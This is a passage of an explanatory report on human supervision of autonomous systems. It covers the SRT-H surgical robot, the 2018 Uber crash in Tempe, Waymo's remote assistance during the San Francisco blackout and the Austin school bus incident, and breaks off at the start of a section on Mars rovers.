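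SRT-H has two learned policies. Every three seconds, the upper one uses recent camera images to produce an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". If something has gone wrong, it produces a correction instead, such as "move the right gripper away from me". The lower policy turns the instruction into roughly the next two seconds of motion. To teach SRT-H to recover, the researchers put the tools in bad positions and recorded how a person got out of them.

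SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. It had to do so because its high-level policy picked the right type of correction only 70% of the time.

The lower policy takes instructions in words, so a surgeon can give them. *SRT-H* (2025), the project's own page, recommends spoken feedback as a simple way to guide a surgical robot and expresses the hope that the system will learn from each correction. Nobody had to intervene in the eight tests, so their perfect score doesn't show how well people can correct the robot's mistakes by speaking to it. Speech seems fine for correcting a misplaced gripper, but it is probably too slow for a torn artery, where the surgeon would have to take over by hand.

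SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved the instruments less and more smoothly. The comparison included only one surgeon, and the instruments did not clip or cut, so that both could work on the same tissue. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot "quite slow so we can intervene if something happens". The robot was therefore slower partly so that a person could step in, but how much slower is unclear because nobody has reported a full-speed run.

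### Into living animals

Krieger said the next tests would be on live pigs. By September 2026 a different group had tested a learned policy on live rabbits. Yee and colleagues recorded surgeons removing the appendix with ordinary instruments, trained a policy on 849 of those recordings, and ran it on two general-purpose robot arms. The policy completed the operation in three of four animals. In the fourth, a built-in limit on the arm's joints stopped it.

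Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy. The surgeon had a small but essential role, selecting each phase of the operation with a keypress, because the software meant to identify the phase from video failed with the endoscope used that day. The electric cutting tool would fire only if the policy requested it twice in a row, the tool's jaw was closed, and an operator's safety lock allowed it, among other checks.

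Another 2026 experiment automated only the camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a surgeon with 27 years' experience finished an operation in 16.2 minutes, and the camera needed no human help for 90.8% of that time. A surgeon with 5 years' experience took 35.4 minutes for the same operation, and that share fell to 76.6%, with four manual interventions. With only one surgeon at each level, this is little more than anecdotal evidence, but it is slightly worrying because the less experienced surgeon presumably needed the help more and also had to correct it more often.

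Autonomous tumour removal is further off. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* counts only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass. In one of them, the robot peeled a rubber tumour off a soft pad.

### What patients would gain or lose

The best argument for autonomy is consistency. Uneven stitches can leak and surgeons get tired, so a robot that sutured evenly all day would be worth having even if it took longer. Krieger expects caseloads to rise as populations age, and wants surgeons to be able to watch the robot do parts of an operation. Supervising would take less effort than operating, but surgeons still couldn't treat another patient at the same time.

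The loss of generality looks harder to fix than the loss of speed. STAR needed the bowel positioned within a certain working region, and SRT-H needed at least 16,000 short demonstrations for one stage of one operation. Under direct control, a surgeon can use the same machine on a kidney and a bowel in the same day, and can cope with anatomy that no training recording contains.

None of the experiments shows that a patient would do better. Tissue on a bench doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and laboratory animals are mostly young and healthy, without the inflammation and old scars that make human operations difficult. Evenly spaced stitches help a patient only if they lead to fewer leaks, and STAR was tested on too few pigs to show that. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI.

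The samples are also far too small. If a robot succeeds in eight operations out of eight, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Surgeons injure the bile duct in well under 1% of gallbladder removals, so a robot could injure it several times as often and still complete eight operations without doing so. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 operations would take about 3,000 in a row without a failure.

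A supervising surgeon is supposed to handle that uncertainty, as surgeons already do for the Level 2 and 3 robots on the market. But STAR's operators mostly corrected stitches while the robot waited, and SRT-H's supervisors had nothing to correct. Neither experiment measured how quickly a surgeon can take over when something tears after half an hour of watching a competent robot.

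## A test car with a human supervisor

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez had been supervising the car on public roads for 39 minutes. She sat behind a working steering wheel and pedals, so she did not depend on a radio link and her commands would reach the car without delay. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

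### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was dark, but street lamps lit the road. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
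| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer round, and holds off braking for 1 second | Still looking down |
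| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated driving switches off | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors found Herzberg early enough, but the software never detected that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not detect her sideways movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lanes. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

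Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required very hard or very abrupt braking. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. If the car could still avoid the collision after the delay, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

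The Volvo's brakes could probably have slowed the car much more. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and needed roughly 21 metres to stop at the deceleration police measured for that road, about 9 metres per second squared. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but slowly.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed in these simulations that its sensors worked perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reconstructed the crash on a test track, the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

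### What the operator could have done

Vasquez clearly met two of the four conditions of control, the authority to intervene and a working means of doing so. Uber's procedures told her to take over in an emergency, and she could do so by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. She also knew the system reasonably well, having completed a three-week training programme and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But she did not know what was happening on the road, because she was looking down.

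Looking down also left Vasquez too little time to prevent the crash, because she looked up only about 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. This estimate may be slightly too strict, because it requires full braking to start about 2 seconds before impact. Based on the stopping distance above, a driver could have started up to 0.8 seconds later.

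The final alert came too late to help her, giving her only 0.2 seconds to respond. Earlier in the trip, when the car warned her that automated driving was disengaging, she took control after 3 seconds. A car at 71 km/h travels about 59 metres in that time. This was only one takeover by one person, and she may have seen no reason to hurry.

The supervisor looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. A television programme was streaming to her phone throughout. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later claimed that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees, according to Fox News.

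### Why people supervise badly

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of failure 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers of these plants automated whatever they could because they considered human operators unreliable, then left those operators to notice when the automation had failed and to take over.

Bainbridge argues that this job requires practice that the automation has taken away. Physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may now be inexperienced. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, and people taking over manual control might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to build one. In an emergency, they have to act without that picture, when the task calls for more skill than usual.

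Attention is also a problem. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance research, Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known task, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported the occasional double step.

That limit may not apply directly to driving, since a driver has more to look at than someone watching a dial. It also fits the Tempe crash poorly, because Vasquez's longest look away came only about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. A better explanation is complacency, where people stop checking a machine because it rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

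Making the machine more reliable therefore gives its supervisor less practice and less reason to pay attention. This can make a more reliable car less safe, as in the following invented example. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 10 hours and its supervisor catches 99% of the failures. Over 10,000 hours, the supervisor misses 10. If engineers make the car five times as reliable but the supervisor's catch rate drops to 90%, the supervisor misses 20. If they make it 100 times as reliable as the original and the supervisor catches only half, the supervisor misses 5.

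So a better machine can make the combination of machine and supervisor more dangerous before making it safer. In the last case, the car is the safest of the three, but the supervisor fails to stop it half the time when it goes wrong. A company might reasonably accept that, but the supervisor doesn't have unconditional control.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields, found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable. This does not mean that people should leave the car. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists for treating variation in human performance as a liability, and argues that few of their usual solutions would work without that variation. Someone who can improvise is useful when the software meets something its designers never considered, but only if that person notices in time.

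Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever it costs. She says engineers should not build the process if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In Tempe, Uber had disabled an automatic response and was relying on a person instead.

### Alarms, shorter shifts and a second person

Uber already had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so after a report of a possible violation. Even so, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. After the crash, it installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

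Such an alarm might have helped in the last six seconds, depending on its setting. If it had sounded after 3 seconds of looking down, Vasquez would have had about 3 seconds left, which might have been enough. An alarm after 5 seconds would have come too late. The alarm would probably have been more useful earlier in the trip, since the 26.5-second look away would have triggered it more than 20 minutes before the crash. But a camera can only check where someone is looking, not whether they notice what is there. Bainbridge makes a similar point about the old practice of having operators log readings, which people can write down without noticing what the numbers are.

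Shorter shifts look like a weaker remedy, at least for this crash. Before it, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving. Afterwards, it limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes, so the new limit would have made no difference. Taking the half-hour figure literally would mean swapping supervisors every 30 minutes, four times as often as the new rule requires a break.

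A second person could catch hazards that the first misses. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's cars carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet simplified the recording, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB says that the second operator had also helped watch the road and reminded the driver to do the job. If each of two people independently missed one hazard in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred. The real benefit is probably smaller, because they might talk to each other or each rely on the other to watch.

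Uber went back to two people in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018. By late 2019 it had also restored Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay, cut its top test speed from about 72 km/h to 40, and confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. After so many changes at once, even a perfect safety record would not have shown whether the alarm or the second person made the difference. The changes give some idea of what better supervision required, since Uber doubled the staff in each car, cut the top speed to just over half and tested on a much shorter route.

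### Steering together

The supervisor can also do part of the driving. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so each can push against the other and the driver can feel which way the automation is steering. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver pushes hard enough, and gradually takes over again after the driver stops.

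*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each made four runs in each mode. On every run, the automation steered without warning towards a motorcyclist, whom the car would hit unless the driver intervened.

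Drivers reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a larger margin before a collision, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their peak steering force was also lower. But George and colleagues timed reactions differently in the two modes. Under shared control, timing stopped when the driver's push first conflicted with the automation's, whereas under traded control it depended on the driver gaining authority over the steering. This may explain some of the large difference in reaction time. The smaller difference in collision margin is more convincing because it was measured the same way in both modes.

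Drivers rated their control higher under shared control. But once the analysis accounted for the steering mode, slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having enough control. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who react late have to make bigger corrections, which may make them feel more in charge. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when the wheel resisted them less, although the car was following a prerecorded path and could not adapt to anyone. Supervisors' own ratings therefore seem a poor measure of how much control they have.

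The experiment provides little evidence about boredom because each run lasted under two minutes, every automated run contained a failure, and the researchers had told participants to expect dangerous mistakes. Vasquez, by contrast, was on a route she had completed 73 times. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the university's student and research community. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring control, and do not claim that the results apply to drivers generally.

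Shared steering could still help in an ordinary car whose driver is supposed to stay involved. It is less suited to testing a driverless car, because testers can't tell whether the car can drive alone if its operator is always helping to steer.

### How the blame fell

Vasquez was the person criminally punished. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Associated Press). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

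The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but it found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

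Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title phrase for cases where responsibility falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish had been developing the idea since before the Tempe crash. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, which describes an earlier talk, questions the assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine.

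Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had working brakes and would probably have had time to use them if she had been watching the road instead of her phone. An attentive operator who could not have noticed the danger until an alert 0.2 seconds before impact would fit it much better. But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people are known to do badly, taken away her colleague and rarely checked on her. It had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, which suggests that someone else in her seat could easily have done the same.

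The Arizona State Law Journal asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. An attentive driver would have had a few seconds to respond, which is short but manageable. It is much less reasonable to expect a driver to stay that attentive through months of uneventful driving.

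## A robotaxi fleet with remote helpers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat and nobody continuously watching the cars remotely. It uses remote assistance, in which a car's software requests help from a person when it has low confidence about what to do. This means nobody has to monitor a car continuously, the job that Rafaela Vasquez did badly in Tempe. The drawback is that the software won't request help when it assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

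### Advice that the car can refuse

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, the number Waymo recalled that month, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). With 70 agents on duty, each would have had 64 cars instead of 43, although Waymo says it adjusts its staffing to demand.

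Waymo gave more detail to Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven companies about their remote helpers. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from the self-driving lorry company Aurora. Waymo says its agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. An answer typically reaches the car within seconds, and the agent then takes the next request, usually from a different car. Cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

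The car can also reject the advice. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to ride into it.

The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of the agents work. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The difference hardly matters because an agent needs several seconds to look and reply. No agent could answer fast enough to prevent a collision, and Waymo doesn't claim that one could. The car brakes and swerves on its own, and Waymo has designed it to find a suitable place to pull over if it loses contact.

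A separate team, based entirely in the United States, deals with crashes, the police and towing. Its members can also prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move out of the lane at 2 mph (3 km/h). As of February, they had used this tool only in training.

An agent therefore has much less than run-time control, because they can't step in uninvited or compel the car to do anything. The company has more power, because it can order every car in a city to park.

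### Tesla's operators can drive

Tesla gives its operators more direct control. Tesla's March 2026 reply to Markey describes staff in Austin and Palo Alto who can change a robotaxi's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. As a last resort they can drive it remotely, but they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then go no faster than 10 mph (16 km/h).

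The low limit makes sense given the timing condition. If the round-trip delay is 0.3 seconds, then with the 1.5-second decision and hard braking assumed earlier, a car at 10 mph (16 km/h) travels about 9.5 metres after a hazard appears before it stops. At 50 km/h, it travels about 39 metres. Tesla didn't disclose its delays.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites work by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report doesn't specify whether this delay is one-way or round-trip. The delay for Waymo's American agents is half the limit if it is one-way, and equal to the limit if it is round-trip. A limit on delay also means little without a speed, because in 300 milliseconds a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h) and 4.2 metres at 50 km/h.

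Remote driving is most useful when a car has stopped in a bad place. A Tesla operator can drive the car out of the way, while a Waymo car that doesn't act on remote advice may have to stay there until someone comes to move it, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December a fire damaged an electricity substation. The outage began at 1.09 pm and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city.

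Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from an agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had adopted these checks as a precaution in its early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes for a reply.

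KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but one car could have stopped several times, so the number of cars was probably lower. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, about 60 in all.

Stalled cars hindered the emergency services at least three times. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie says in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*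 (2025) that he eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm, nearly five hours after the lights began to fail.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete. The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but the design assumed that an agent would usually be free.

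The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is more critical of the design itself. A car that pauses in an active lane has not reached a safe state, since other people may need the lane, and Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to exclude such stops. He says a car that pauses where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4, where the system handles its own failures. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could have wasted time, because a car that had its answer might still have been stuck behind one that didn't.

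### How many cars one person can serve

The number of agents that a fleet keeps busy follows from a simple formula, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

requests per second × seconds per request = agents busy, on average.

Suppose each request takes an agent 20 seconds. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, they send 0.83 requests a second and occupy about 17 agents. If 1,000 cars each ask every two minutes, they send 8.3 requests a second and occupy about 167 agents, ten times as many for a fleet a third the size.

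Seventeen is an average, so a company also needs spare agents for busy moments. If requests for help arrive independently, about 25 agents in total would be enough roughly 98% of the time. In a blackout, dark traffic lights trigger requests across the fleet at the same time, so a margin based on ordinary days is far too small.

Suppose only 70 agents served those 1,000 cars. At 20 seconds a request, they could answer 3.5 requests a second, so each car would get an answer every 286 seconds. It would drive for 100 of those seconds, spend 20 being helped, and wait in a queue for the other 166. The queue wouldn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but each car would stand still about two thirds of the time. Waymo hasn't published the real request rates, and its agents handle only the kinds of request they're certified for, so the actual queue may have been shorter or longer.

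Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can serve fan-out. It is roughly the time between a robot's requests divided by the time each request takes. One agent can serve 180 cars in the calm example but only 6 in the blackout example. Waymo had 43 cars per agent in February. If each request takes 20 seconds and the whole fleet is on the road, agents can keep up as long as each car sends a request no more than about once every 14 minutes.

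Giving every car its own operator would remove the queue, but it would require 3,000 people on duty instead of 70. Covering one post round the clock takes about 4.2 full-time workers, so the total staff would rise from about 300 to 12,600. At 400,000 rides a week, each ride would take about an hour and a quarter of operator time, compared with less than two minutes under Waymo's arrangement. This estimate is somewhat high because it includes operators for parked cars, but even half that time is more than an ordinary taxi driver spends on most city trips.

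A company can reduce the load by hiring more agents, answering faster or having its cars request help less often. After the blackout, Waymo mainly chose the last of these, and began giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they would more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also told city supervisors in March that it had improved its staffing for surges and set up a way to prioritise problems, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, two weeks after publishing the number of agents and the size of the fleet.

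Having the cars ask for confirmation less often is a sensible remedy, though it removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually manage a dark junction, but Waymo hasn't reported how many crossings followed an agent's confirmation, so it is hard to tell how much the check contributed. It is fairly clear that a precaution meant to make each car safer held up an ambulance on 20 December. The city would probably have been safer that evening with less run-time human control over each junction.

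### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was loading students, after it sent a relevant question to a remote helper and received the wrong answer. The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that doesn't yet determine the cause.

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for this signal. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. An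 agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

In this case, a person had authority over the car's decision and a working means of using it, and the result was a traffic violation that the car had avoided until then. Errors like this one count against human confirmation as a safeguard. Formal models can address more exactly how far a machine should defer to a fallible person.

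The case also weakens all seven companies' assurance to Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. When it requests help because its software can't resolve a situation, rejecting a wrong answer is much harder. The protection therefore works best against collisions and is probably weakest for traffic rules, where the car may need human help most.

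Distance doesn't seem to explain the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so the typical delay would have been about 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still. Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence, but its criticism of Waymo over licences concerns overseas staff. The error wasn't limited to people working remotely, since the drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus and could see it directly.

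The car also might not have behaved properly if left alone. In December 2025 Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars to correct software that could let them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. Most of the violations happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the fix on 9 November 2026. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

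Agents are worth consulting about school buses if they correct more of the cars' mistakes than they introduce. Determining this would require a record of every query about a bus, the agent's answer, and what the car would have done without it. A single wrong "No" is not enough evidence.

Other people had even less control than the agent. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* recounts that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. The district could see the problem clearly but had neither the authority nor the means to stop the cars.

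### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often people help their cars. Waymo treated the figure as a trade secret and said the raw number of requests isn't material to how well the cars drive, partly because the cars resolve most questions themselves. It also said that requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies don't measure these rates in a standard way, so comparing them could mislead.

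This argument has some merit. A car that asks often may be incompetent or just cautious, and Waymo's cars became less cautious after the blackout without necessarily becoming more capable. But Markey had also asked how often the human's input changed what the car did, which is much more informative, and the companies withheld that too. Without the request rate, outsiders can't use the load formula to check whether a fleet has enough agents for the next blackout.

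Senator Edward J. Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use overseas agents, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no American driving licence. Waymo replied that its agents in the Philippines hold local licences, learn American road rules and leave the most complex cases to the US team. That answer seems reasonable for tasks such as checking whether a car is clean, but less so for judging who has priority at an unusual junction.

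The delays in Markey's report are less worrying than they sound. Usual one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 on the link from Motional's cars to its operators, with worst cases of 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. The report acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. For a car that does its own braking, a half-second delay matters far less than several minutes in a queue, which the report does not cover.

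Neither Tesla nor Aurora gave figures for its delays. The omission matters more for Tesla, because its operators are allowed to drive the vehicles remotely. Aurora doesn't allow remote driving, and it says that a lorry that gets no reply to a query will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

### The safety record

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the time of its letter. The company says they were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, and 88% fewer in San Francisco alone. If these figures are even roughly right, keeping people out of the fast decisions hasn't made the cars more dangerous than ordinary traffic, and has probably made them much safer.

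The figures come from Waymo and depend on its estimate of what human drivers would have done on the same streets. They also can't show much about deaths. American traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused about one and a half deaths over the distance the figures cover, which is too few for a useful comparison.

Koopman points out that the software keeps changing, so miles driven by an old version may not predict how a new one behaves. His example is Waymo's school bus violations. If they were new in autumn 2025, the earlier miles had not predicted them, and if they were old, Waymo had either missed them or not corrected them. He estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

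A count of serious crashes also leaves out the ambulance that waited 40 minutes and the bus incident on East Oltorf Street, in which nobody was hurt. The overall rate combines the effects of the agents and the software. To measure the agents' contribution, Waymo would have to compare similar trips with and without help, or at least publish what happened after each answer.

### Stopping a whole fleet

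In November 2026, California's regulator and Waymo took the company's driverless cars off freeways without any remote agent taking part in the decision. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from its freeways on 11 November, after three drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

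Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that eleven Waymo cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October, and that Waymo had recalled about 3,900 cars in June over similar behaviour. The company says there were no injuries or collisions. A remote agent is a poor defence against this kind of mistake because a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, and the software may never request help if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

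The regulator's control took days rather than the seconds the timing condition would have required, but it applied to every car at once and the software could not reject it. Human drivers who misread traffic cones have to learn one at a time, whereas Waymo can correct or withdraw thousands of cars together. For the same reason, one bad update could spread a fault to all of them.

Waymo filed another recall at the same time, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car had followed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software for this by 6 November. The officer was nearby and had the authority to direct the car, but could control it only while visible to its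 cameras.

Lawmakers have mostly tried to make Waymo and its rivals easier to reach. A California law, AB 1777, required companies from 1 July 2026 to connect emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds, about a hundredth of the longest wait during the blackout. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill in late July to set standard procedures for robotaxis that encounter emergency crews. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is drafting his own bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

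Another California bill, SB 1246, would go further. It would require remote assistants to work in the United States and hold a California driving licence, set staffing standards, and make companies fit a manual override that trained emergency staff could use. It has passed the state Senate, according to EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese’s SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards*. The override would have helped the firefighters in San Francisco more than the licence rule would. The effect of the staffing standard depends heavily on how regulators write it. A fixed number of cars per agent would be easy to enforce, but the number an agent can serve varies widely, from 180 on a normal afternoon in the example above to 6 once the traffic lights fail. A limit on how long a car may block a lane while it waits for an answer would address what went wrong more directly.

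## A Mars rover minutes away by radio

Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover directly, because radio signals take too long to reach it. The planets are between roughly 55 million and 400 million kilometres apart, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes 3 to 22 minutes each way. If a rover photographed a rock in its path, an operator's order to stop would arrive 6 to 44 minutes later, even if the operator replied instantly.

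About every two years, Mars also passes behind the Sun, which disrupts radio contact. NASA's Perseverance rover stood still for about a month because the disruption made sending commands risky, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed A Marathon On Mars*. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates the car-sized rover, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to collect rock samples.

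### One plan a day

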